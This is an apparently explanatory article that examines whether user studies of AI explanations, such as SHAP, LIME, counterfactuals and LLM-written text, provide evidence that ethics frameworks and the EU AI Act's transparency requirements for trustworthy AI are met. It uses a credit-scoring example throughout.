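# Do user studies of AI explanations show that ethical requirements for trustworthy AI are met?

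## What AI explanations and user studies are

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds and tests explanations of AI systems. Such an explanation is information that a person receives about why a system produced an output or how it generally works. The field exists because many widely used models, such as neural networks, are black boxes, too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. For example, a bank might refuse a loan because its scoring system rates the application as too risky, and the applicant wants to know why. In the United States, a rule dating back to 1976 requires creditors to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026).

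Ethics frameworks for trustworthy AI ask for explanations, partly so that people can trust the systems that affect them. An EU expert group called this principle explicability in its 2019 guidelines. Researchers test whether explanations work by running user studies, which are experiments or surveys in which people use or judge an AI system or its explanations. Developers sometimes offer good results from these studies as evidence that a system meets the ethical requirement. The question is whether people's success with an explanation, or their approval of it, shows that the system deserves their trust.

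### Kinds of explanation

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-scoring model from a public set of 32,581 loan applications and published one applicant's case in detail. The applicant is 34, rents a home, earns $92,000 a year and wants to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The model's estimated probability of default is 94%, well above the cut-off of about 36%, so a lender who followed the model would refuse the loan.

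One way to explain the score is feature attribution, which gives each input, or feature, a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. Here loan size received +0.33, about three times the next largest figure. Income received −0.06 and the venture purpose −0.07, so both lowered the estimated risk. Pratama and Tseng got these numbers by averaging the results of two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME.

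SHAP borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. It takes the average change in the output when a feature joins each possible combination of the other features. The contributions then add up to the score:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

where f(x) is the model's output for this applicant, φ₀ is its average output and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. LIME works differently. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that formula serve as the attributions. The two methods need not agree. Across the applicants that Pratama and Tseng examined, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but LIME's first was SHAP's eleventh.

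For images, the features are pixels, and the attribution is usually a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. A heatmap shows which regions mattered but not what the network did with them. In an example from Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the heatmap of a dog photograph for the label "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute".

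A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with an income of £45,000. In their general form, the system returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and it would have returned p′ if those values had been v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with everything else constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but Wachter and colleagues added that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since some facts about a person are easier to alter than others. The method does not require explaining the model's internal logic.

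Example-based explanations set the case beside others. The refused applicant might see several earlier applications that resembled this one and received similar scores.

More recently, researchers have had language models write the reasons in ordinary prose, either by putting existing attributions into words or by inferring the reasons without them. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) compares the two approaches on credit-risk models and reports that, without attributions, the language models' rankings of the factors generally matched the scoring model poorly. Language models can still get the reasons wrong when they are given attributions. Pratama and Tseng passed the main factors in their worked case to a small language model, which wrote a fluent paragraph that attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and venture purpose, although the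 attributions showed that all three had lowered it. The paragraph did not mention the size of the loan. One case with one small model gives no error rate, but the text would have looked fine to anyone who had not seen the attributions. Banks have been cautious about this use of language models, and in November 2025 supervisors at the ECB, the euro area's central bank, wrote that no banks had reported using generative AI for credit scoring.

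All these explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure describes the model's score after the model has produced it. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly. A lender could use a short list of rules, such as "if the loan exceeds half of yearly income and the applicant has defaulted before, refuse". The rule that applied is then the reason for the refusal. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with models of this kind, because their explanations match what they compute. Her main example is a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes but predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that takes more than 130 factors.

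Simpler models can still be less accurate. In Pratama and Tseng's test data, the black-box model wrongly flagged 40 of 5,095 sound borrowers as likely defaulters, while logistic regression, a standard and much simpler formula, wrongly flagged 570 and also missed more of the real defaults. This doesn't refute Rudin, since logistic regression is only one of many readable models. But some systems have no known readable version. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put language models in this group, where post hoc methods are often the only ones available.

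### How a user study works

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, ran a study with the usual parts. The 236 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, earned £1.50 each for estimating house prices with the help of an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The control group received no explanations. The other groups received SHAP scores, single counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature instead of one value. Because assignment was random, a clear difference between the groups' results is probably due to the explanations. The control group lets the researchers check whether people do just as well without an explanation.

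Everyone then worked through three blocks:

- In the first, participants saw a house's details, the AI's prediction and any explanation, and estimated the true price. They did this for 20 houses.
- In the second, they saw only the details of another 20 houses and estimated both the true price and what the AI would predict.
- In the third, they chose 30 times between the AI's estimate and their own. Better accuracy raised their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

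The researchers compared the groups' results on these tasks, which were the study's outcome measures. In the first block, people with interval counterfactuals came closer to the true price than the control group. They also chose the AI more often in the third block, but only when they could see all the details of the house. The other two explanations made no significant difference, and no explanation made people better at guessing the AI's prediction.

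Röber and colleagues interpret the first result as a gain in understanding of the model. A simpler interpretation is that the explanation persuaded some participants to stay near the AI's figure. Because participants tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, this would have improved their scores whether or not they understood the model.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Slightly more than 55% of the studies used a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one condition. About 30% used a within-subjects design, in which every participant goes through all the conditions. Röber and colleagues call their own study within-subjects, although each of their participants saw only one kind of explanation. Within-subjects designs need fewer people, which makes them popular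 when the participants are scarce experts. One such study had five radiologists, while one between-subjects study had 1,250 participants.

Most participants in user studies of AI explanations are not experts in AI. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* and found that 56 tested only AI novices. Some of these novices were experts in another field, such as medicine, but 31 of the 65 studies tested only lay users.

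### Understanding, satisfaction, trust and reliance

A user study may measure whether people understand a system, trust it, act on its output and like its explanation. A good result on one measure does not imply a good result on the others.

User studies can measure perceived understanding, which is how well participants say they understand, or demonstrated understanding, which is what they can do that requires understanding. Röber and colleagues' second block tested demonstrated understanding by asking participants to guess the AI's prediction. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured perceived understanding by having 128 participants rate several scenarios, including credit risk, with and without written explanations. On a five-point scale, average perceived understanding was 3.61 without explanations and 3.96 with them, and average perceived trust was 3.76 without them and 4.01 with them.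 These ratings show a difference in how people felt, but not whether anyone understood more, and Rong and colleagues warn that perceived and actual understanding often differ.

Satisfaction is a user's opinion of the explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) measures it separately from understanding. Participants first answered comprehension questions about two credit applicants they had not seen before, then rated whether the explanation was easy to understand and detailed enough.

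Trust is an attitude of confidence in a system, and reliance is acting on its output, whatever one's attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. For example, a loan officer may have to use a computer's score because their employer insists on it. People can also rely more on the source they trust less. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of the social barriers to approaching an expert. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so more reliance is not always better.

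Researchers do not use these words consistently. Röber and colleagues call choosing the AI's estimate "demonstrated trust", while Mangold and colleagues define trust as a form of reliance. The label on a result is therefore a poor guide to what participants did. Of the 28 trust questionnaires that Mangold and colleagues found, only four had been even partly validated, meaning there was evidence that the questions measure what researchers intend.

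Trust also differs from trustworthiness. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes trust as a psychological state of the user and trustworthiness as a set of properties of the system, such as competence and reliability. Trustworthiness also includes the conduct of the people who run the system. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), both trust and trustworthiness depend on the task, so someone may sensibly trust a system for one job and not for another.

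Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. A loan officer who reads the fluent paragraph about the venture applicant may come away confident in the system's explanations, although this one had the reasons backwards. Another lender's system may be accurate and well tested, with staff who promptly correct mistakes, yet an applicant who once suffered from an error in a credit record may still distrust it. The first system would score higher on a trust questionnaire. The frameworks need warranted trust, which people hold because the system is trustworthy and which would weaken if it were not.

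### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most published explanation methods have not been tested in a user study. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to identify 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human testing, such as "user evaluation". The researchers read those papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included a human study.

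The figure is probably too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts. It missed any paper that described its user study only in the main text or in terms the search did not include. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. Other counts, which start from narrower sets of papers, are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and 11% included user studies. An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, covering 300 papers from top AI conferences, put the share at one in five. In all these counts, only a small minority of machine-learning papers include user studies. They are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which neither of the last two counts was meant to cover.

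Practice outside the journals looks similar. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Of the respondents, 59% had wanted the explanations to increase trust, and 12% had run a user study.

Existing studies vary widely in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to judge tools meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable.

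## What ethics frameworks require of explanations

In Europe, most discussion of trustworthy AI starts from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In 2018 the Commission brought together 52 people from universities, companies and civil society as the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the guidelines. They are not legally binding, but the EU's AI Act, which is binding, refers to them and lists their requirements in its introductory recitals.

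The group's guidelines have three layers. The first consists of four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The second consists of seven requirements that put the principles into practice. They cover human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, the protection of personal data, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. The third is a list of questions that developers can ask about their own systems. Transparency is the requirement closest to explicability, and it contains most of the group's demands on explanations.

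A system should meet all seven requirements to count as trustworthy. Accuracy falls under technical robustness and safety, and redress for people harmed by a decision falls under accountability. A lender's system could therefore explain its decisions clearly and still not count as trustworthy because it makes too many mistakes or treats some groups unfairly.

### What counts as transparency

The guidelines divide transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Each needs different evidence, as the example of a lender with a credit-scoring model shows.

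| Part | What the guidelines ask for | What could show that the lender complies |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Records of the data, the algorithms and the system's decisions | An auditor can work out from the records why the model rated an applicant as too risky |
| Explainability | Decisions that people can understand and trace; where a system significantly affects people's lives, timely explanations suited to the recipient's expertise | Loan officers and applicants can follow the explanations, and the explanations match what the model did |
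| Communication | Notice that people are dealing with an AI system, and information about its abilities and limits | Loan officers and applicants know that a model is involved and roughly how often it is wrong |

User studies can provide some of the evidence for explainability and communication, since both depend partly on what people understand. They provide little evidence for traceability, which depends on the lender's records.

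Explainability in the guidelines also covers more than the explanations most researchers test. The expert group wanted organisations to explain the human decisions around a system, such as why they deployed it and how far it shapes their decision-making. Feature attributions and counterfactuals don't contain this information. For example, a loan applicant can't learn from SHAP scores whether the loan officer was free to overrule the model.

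### Trust and contestability

According to the guidelines, explicability matters because it is "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust" and because people cannot properly contest a decision without information about how it was made.

Gaining users' trust and helping people contest decisions are different purposes, and they often involve different people. The users of a credit-scoring system are mostly the lender's staff, while the person with a reason to contest a refusal is the applicant, who may never see the system. Success also has to be judged differently, because researchers can try to measure trust with a questionnaire, but a challenge to a decision has a fair chance only if the explanation gives the real reasons for it.

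An explanation can reassure a reader but mislead someone who acts on it. In Pratama and Tseng's worked case, the language model's paragraph wrongly blamed the applicant's income, among other things. A reader might find that paragraph reassuring, but an applicant who believed it might collect payslips to prove a higher income, when the largest factor was the size of the loan.

The expert group did not require an explanation in every case. It accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a black-box model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. Developers may then have to use other measures, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of an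 error are. The group contrasted inaccurate shopping recommendations, which raise little ethical concern, with systems that assess whether a convicted person should get parole.

A developer could therefore satisfy the principle without explaining individual outputs, leaving no explanations for a user study to test. Post hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME make the exception harder to apply. They return attributions for almost any model, so a developer can nearly always produce something that looks like an explanation. Whether a real explanation was possible depends on how accurate the attributions are, and the guidelines set no standard for accuracy.

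### Checklists that ask about users' understanding

Chapter III of the guidelines contained a pilot assessment list for developers. Its questions covered whether they had assessed to what extent people could understand the system's decisions, made sure there was an explanation of its choices that all users could understand, and looked for the simplest and most interpretable model that could do the task. The questions on communication covered whether developers told users the reasons and criteria behind the system's outcomes in terms that suited the audience.

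None of these questions required a study with participants. But a developer who claims that all users can understand an explanation needs some basis for the claim, and the obvious way to get one is to test the explanation on users.

Organisations tried out the pilot list in the second half of 2019. According to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), more than 350 stakeholders took part, and the expert group presented the final checklist, ALTAI, in July 2020. The group had shortened the list and cut back on adjectives that were open to interpretation.

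ALTAI is more direct about user research. It asks developers whether they explained the system's decisions to users, and whether they continuously survey users to find out if they understand those decisions. A developer could reasonably offer a user survey as evidence in response.

The survey described in ALTAI involves the system's actual users, whereas researchers mostly recruit people who will never use the system outside the experiment. Unlike most published studies, it also continues after release, so it could show whether an update has made the system harder to understand.

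It also has a weakness, because asking people whether they understand measures perceived understanding. Loan officers could answer yes every year and still be wrong about what drives the scores. Neither of the two questions is about whether the explanation matches what the model did.

ALTAI's section on human agency and oversight also includes questions about whether users might rely on the system too much and what the developer has done to prevent this. By that standard, explanations that make people follow a system more often are not necessarily an improvement.

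A completed checklist is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because ALTAI is a self-assessment. The online version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, lets organisations choose the elements relevant to their system and add others. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (2026), Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud examined how consistent the results are by applying the checklist to a product recommender on a Norwegian marketplace for used goods.

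Three researchers, whose combined expertise covered human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, discussed a practice round and then each completed the checklist separately. Two senior employees of the company that ran the platform completed a fourth assessment together. The online tool converted each set of answers into a score for every requirement. On transparency, one researcher's answers scored zero and the other two researchers' answers each scored about 3. The company's answers scored about 4, and no score in the study was higher.

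The company may have known more than the researchers about what it told its customers. But it had bought the recommender from a supplier, and its senior staff could not answer several questions about how the recommender worked internally. Four assessments of one system are too few to show how much of the gap came from knowledge and how much from leniency. Tokas and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful for starting a discussion but should not be read as objective measurements of trustworthiness. If people answering the transparency questions can disagree this much about one system, a good score needs support from evidence that others can inspect.

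Later question lists still cover users' understanding. The *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) has 32 questions on transparency, explainability and communication. Its explainability questions are meant to assess how well users can interpret and understand a system's decisions. Clear explanations are intended to help users "trust and effectively use the system", which suggests that one explanation would serve both purposes.

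### Tests with participants

The German assessment catalogue *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) goes further and makes the reactions of test participants part of a criterion. It is intended for developers who want to make a system trustworthy and for auditors who have to check one. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues wrote it at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and the University of Bonn, and it was first published in German in 2021.

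The catalogue covers six dimensions of trustworthiness: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, the developer first analyses how much protection the application requires. Each dimension contains several risk areas. For each area, the developer analyses the risks, sets objectives, chooses criteria for judging whether the objectives have been met, and documents the measures taken. Each risk area then receives an overall assessment.

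Transparency has one risk area for users and affected persons, and others for experts, auditors and changes to the system over time. The first includes the criterion most directly relevant to user studies, TR-R-UA-CR-01, which calls for a significant proportion of test persons to confirm that the explanations are comprehensible.

A user study is the right kind of evidence here. If the lender tested its explanations on suitable participants and most of them could follow the reasons, it would have a good case that it met this criterion. The result would still depend on what counts as a "significant proportion", since the criterion gives no number. It would also depend on how the study measured understanding, because participants who can use an explanation to answer questions provide stronger evidence than participants who only say that it is clear. The risk area includes affected persons, so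 a study of loan officers alone would not show whether applicants could follow the explanations.

The catalogue also covers more than comprehensibility. It has separate measures for evaluation by people (ME-07) and for testing an explanation's fidelity, meaning how accurately it reflects the model (ME-05). Evaluation by people does not replace the fidelity test, because participants can report that an explanation is easy to follow but usually cannot check it against the model's calculations.

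A training framework from October 2026 makes a similar separation. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, provide a portfolio of 119 practical measures, arranged under ALTAI's seven requirements. Three of them concern the explainability of outputs and decisions:

- Measure 75 is that explanations address the main factors behind an output, at a level that suits the audience, the context and the consequences.
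- Measure 76 is that the organisation evaluates whether the information it gives users "produces adequate understanding", including of the system's limitations and uncertainties.
- Measure 77 is that explanations of AI-supported decisions are sufficient for people to review, justify or contest them.

A user study is a natural way to carry out measure 76. The lender might show loan officers a set of scored applications and check whether they know which kinds of cases the model handles badly. Good results would not establish that the explanations named the main factors, as measure 75 requires, or that a refused applicant received enough information to object, which is part of measure 77.

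Measure 76 also leaves the organisation to define "adequate". A loan officer may need to recognise an unreliable score, while someone who only uses the system to sort applications may need much less. Without a standard set beforehand, a developer could run a study and call the results adequate after seeing them.

Prégent and Grinbaum describe the portfolio as a repertoire of possibilities, not a test of compliance. In their exercises, trainees usually choose no more than eight measures for a project and justify the choice. A measure that serves a requirement in one setting may fail in another. They acknowledge the criticism that checklists can make people think answering the questions guarantees compliance, so they have trainees discuss their answers in groups. They tried the materials in eleven pilot sessions but did not measure what participants learned, so it's too early to say whether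 the training leads to better explanations.

### Understandable and accurate explanations

The clearest separation between an explanation that people understand and one that is true comes from the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues proposed that an explainable system should satisfy four conditions:

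- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how the system works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

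The first principle requires only that a system give a reason, even a confusing or false one. The next two require the reason to be understandable and accurate. An explanation can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. For example, a complete table of SHAP scores might reflect a credit model fairly well but mean nothing to most applicants, while a short paragraph might be clear to everyone but describe the model incorrectly.

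User studies are well suited to testing whether an explanation is meaningful. The answer depends on the audience, so a developer may have to repeat the test for loan officers, applicants and auditors. To check whether an explanation is accurate, developers need tests of faithfulness, which compare the explanation with the model's behaviour.

The two qualities can also conflict, because developers often leave things out to make an explanation easier to follow. NIST allows for this, since an expert and a layperson may need different amounts of detail, and a simple explanation can still be accurate about the points it covers. But a developer who keeps revising an explanation until participants like it may remove something that affected the output.

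Explanation accuracy also differs from decision accuracy. Suppose the lender's model refuses a sound borrower because of an error in a credit record, and the explanation correctly identifies that record as the main reason. The explanation is accurate even though the risk estimate is wrong, and it is useful because it shows the borrower what to correct. Borrowers would probably give a higher rating on a satisfaction questionnaire to an explanation that made the refusal seem sensible.

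Phillips and colleagues also compared AI systems with people, who often give convincing explanations of their decisions that do not reflect how they made them. This may be a reason not to hold machines to an impossible standard, but it also calls for caution about user studies, since people are used to accepting explanations that sound plausible.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the companies that develop or market these systems (providers) to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them (deployers) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A provider that sells a scoring model to a bank, for example, has to supply instructions that cover the model's accuracy and known risks and, where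 applicable, include information that helps to explain its output.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it when necessary. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These duties are closer to appropriate reliance than to trust. If a study found that explanations made loan officers follow the model more often, that would not show that the lender's system complied with Article 14, and it might even be a warning sign. It would be more useful to test whether the officers noticed when the model was wrong. The word "correctly" in Article 14 also requires more than asking people whether an output makes sense to them. Someone who knows the right interpretation has to compare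 the officers' answers with it.

Neither article requires providers to run a user study. However, it would be hard to know whether overseers interpret outputs correctly without watching some of them do it. A well-designed study could therefore form part of a provider's evidence, alongside technical documentation and accuracy tests.

Both articles are mainly about the organisations and staff who use a system. The applicant's claim to an explanation rests mainly on Article 86 of the Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

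Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 13 and 14 were to apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, neither article binds providers of credit-scoring systems as of December 2026.

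### How guidelines use the word "trust"

The AI Act's concern with automation bias contrasts with how most ethics guidelines present trust. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, analysed roughly 100 guidelines from governments, companies and research bodies. Most of those that discussed trust treated it as something good to build, increase or maintain. Only a few warned against blind or excessive trust, and some suggested there might be an appropriate level.

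The guidelines also differed on whom or what people should trust. Some referred to the technology and others to its developers. Many linked trustworthiness to transparency, but others linked it to safety, privacy, fairness, human oversight or economic growth. Reinhardt found no single principle that all the guidelines connected with trustworthy AI, and warned that the word was becoming a label for everything people consider good. A developer's claim that a system meets the requirements for trustworthy AI may therefore mean very different things, depending on the guideline.

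Most of the guidelines treated trust as a means to something else. Australia's framework, for example, described citizens' trust in AI applications as important for obtaining the technology's benefits. On this view, higher trust scores look like success because people who trust a system are more likely to adopt it, but the scores do not show whether the system is good enough for adoption to be beneficial.

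Reinhardt also criticised the guidelines for implying that organisations could produce trust by themselves. People have to grant trust, and they can refuse it even when a system is trustworthy, or withdraw it later. A single questionnaire given straight after an explanation cannot show whether people would withdraw their trust if the system stopped deserving it.

There is also reason to doubt the link between transparency and trust. Drawing on earlier work in sociology and philosophy, Reinhardt points out that people need trust mainly when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Transparency reduces the uncertainty, so it may reduce the need for trust. A loan officer who can check every reason against the applicant's file has less need to trust the model than a colleague who sees only the score. If the first officer gave lower trust ratings than the colleague, the explanations might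 still have worked.

The argument has limits, as Reinhardt acknowledges. Even someone who understood the model completely would have to trust other things, such as the people who run it. Most users also understand far less than that, and a good explanation could reasonably increase their trust by showing that the system relied on sensible grounds.

The survey covers guidelines published by 2022 and leans towards documents in English. Some more recent work is more careful about trust. None of the three explainability measures in Prégent and Grinbaum's portfolio mentions trust, and a separate group of measures is about limiting over-reliance. One of these is for organisations to reassess periodically how much users rely on the system. Prégent and Grinbaum also advise trainers to challenge reasoning such as a trainee's argument that a medical AI system needs no further scrutiny because the patient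 trusts the doctor and the doctor says the system is safe.

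## How participants' understanding is turned into an ethical claim

Suppose a lender tests the explanations from its credit-scoring system on 200 people. Most of them answer questions about the explanations correctly, and the lender concludes that the system meets the requirements for trustworthy AI. Written out in full, its argument has six steps:

1. The participants understood the explanations.
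2. The explanations are true of the system.
3. So the participants understand the system.
4. So their confidence in the system is warranted.
5. The same holds for the people who will use the system in practice.
6. So the system meets the ethical requirement.

This is a reconstruction, and a developer might make the weaker claim that the test is one piece of evidence among several. But the full version shows what else the lender would need to know.

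### What a comprehension score leaves untested

A comprehension score is direct evidence only that participants understood the explanations, and only if the study tested their understanding rather than just asking them to rate it.

Participants' scores usually don't show whether the explanations are true. If an explanation lists income as the main factor, a participant who answers "income" is marked correct, even if loan size affected the model's output far more. Forward simulation, in which participants predict the system's output for a given input, is a partial exception. People who predict well probably know something true about the system, although they may have learned it from common sense or earlier outputs rather than from the explanations.

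A true explanation may also cover very little of the system's behaviour. An applicant might correctly learn that a higher income would have changed the decision, but not learn how the model treats self-employed people or incomplete records. Participants understand the system only as far as the explanations cover the behaviour that matters.

Confidence is warranted only if the system is also good. A loan officer who correctly understands that a model relies on out-of-date records has a reason to distrust it, but would score as well on a comprehension test as an officer who understands a sound model equally well. The lender therefore needs separate evidence that its system is accurate and fair, and that people's confidence would fall if it were not.

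The last two steps depend on facts outside the experiment. Loan officers may have less time than participants and more to lose, and the requirement may cover things that users cannot see, such as redress for applicants. It may also be unclear what score is high enough. As *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) points out, the AI Act sets no tangible threshold for the transparency of high-risk systems, so there is no official pass mark for judging a score of 80%.

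### The explainability-trust hypothesis

The argument can seem shorter than it is, partly because people often assume that explaining AI systems is a way to increase trust in them. Kästner and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, called this assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis and recommended that developers aim for trustworthiness rather than trust.

Explanation has been linked to trust since the early years of the field. In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. They wanted explanations to help people decide whether to trust a model, and in one experiment fewer participants trusted a deliberately bad image classifier after seeing explanations of it. In the same year DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its Explainable AI programme, which aimed to help people understand AI systems, trust them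 appropriately and manage them effectively. Both projects allowed for explanations that lower trust, a possibility that the explainability-trust hypothesis leaves out.

Understanding and trust often appear together. *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) calls explanations "a crucial and powerful way to increase human understanding and trust", but the paper is about helping people trust AI by the right amount. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) finds that earlier research shares the assumption that "we trust what we understand". It argues that this assumption may be incomplete, because people may also need trust when an explanation is hard to give or follow.

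The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* reports that explanations don't consistently increase trust and often reduce it. Reduced trust is not necessarily a failure, since an explanation that reveals an error should make people more cautious. People can also come to trust a system in other ways. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Adde and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-month study of the development of a system that predicts infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The clinicians trusted the system when they could compare its predictions with their own assessments, and did not need detailed explanations of how it worked.

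Even if explanations always increased trust, this would be a poor reason to call a system trustworthy, because they would also increase trust in bad systems.

### An experiment with a good model and a bad one

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, October 2025) illustrates the problem. In the experiment, 15 participants played a game in which they decided on loan applications with advice from two AI models. The "Good AI" was about 90% accurate, while the "Bad AI" was about 65% accurate because Sunny had randomised 40% of the target values.

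Everyone worked with both models but received only one type of explanation. Average trust, on a five-point scale, differed between the types:

| Explanation | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 2.98 |
| Most important factors | 3.51 |
| Factors with added context | 3.87 |
| Interactive, with answers to users' queries | 4.22 |

Sunny describes interactive explanations as "a promising mechanism for building trustworthy AI systems". But it also reports, without giving figures, that participants accepted the Bad AI more readily when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. If this is right, explanations made people more accepting of a model that was wrong about one time in three. One item on the trust questionnaire included the sentence "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Anyone who agreed with this about the Bad AI was mistaken, but their answer would have raised its trust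 score.

On Sunny's more favourable interpretation, people tolerate errors better when a process seems open and lets them take part. It is reasonable to value such a process. An applicant might prefer a fallible system whose decisions they can contest to a slightly more accurate one that nobody can question. But asking questions helps an applicant only if someone corrects the mistakes those questions uncover, and trust ratings can't show whether anyone does.

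The numbers are also weak evidence about trust itself. With 15 people in four conditions, each average comes from about four people. Sunny reports that the sample was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but by standard calculations a comparison of four separate groups would need well over a hundred participants. Sunny calls the results "exploratory rather than definitive" and acknowledges that they rely on self-reports. A larger sample would give better estimates of trust, but it wouldn't justify the claim about trustworthy systems, because the explanations didn't change either model's accuracy.

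People sometimes notice that an explanation is wrong. In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) interviewed seven people who had tried a similar loan system. One of them, a data science student, said, "The explanation didn't reflect what the system actually did". The student could submit several applications and watch how the decisions changed, which a real applicant who receives one refusal usually can't do.

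### How to interpret a link between understanding and trust

*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, a larger study with 128 participants, found a close statistical link between perceived understanding and trust. Participants rated AI systems with and without AI-written explanations, and a mediation analysis estimated how much of the explanations' effect on trust passed through perceived understanding. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points, and each additional point of perceived understanding went with 0.68 points more trust. Multiplying the two gives about 0.24, nearly all of the 0.26-point rise in trust.

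This fits the explainability-trust hypothesis, but the researchers point out two possible explanations for it. Participants may really have understood the systems better, or a logical-sounding text may have given them an "illusion" of understanding.

Besides explanations, the texts also contained claims about accuracy, because the researchers had asked the language model to mention improvements where it had the information. In a scenario about inspecting circuit boards, participants read that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. A participant could take this as a good reason to trust the system without learning anything about how it works. This scenario had the largest increase in perceived understanding and one of the two largest in trust.

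The researchers recommend that developers also test, especially when the stakes are high, whether people understand the explanations, detect errors and rely on the system appropriately.

### Claims that refer to ethics frameworks

Three recent papers connect findings about users with a framework or law on trustworthy AI. They can't show how common this practice is, and they differ in how much other evidence they offer.

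The clearest case is XAIHealth, a procedure for evaluating explainable AI in healthcare. Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, based it partly on the ALTAI checklist and tried it on a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays with 80% accuracy. They declared several of the checklist's requirements met. For example, they found that small changes to an X-ray left its heatmap much the same, and described this as "fulfilling the Technical Robustness and Safety requirement of the ALTAI guidelines". But stable heatmaps are weak evidence that the diagnoses are robust, which is the more important part of that requirement.

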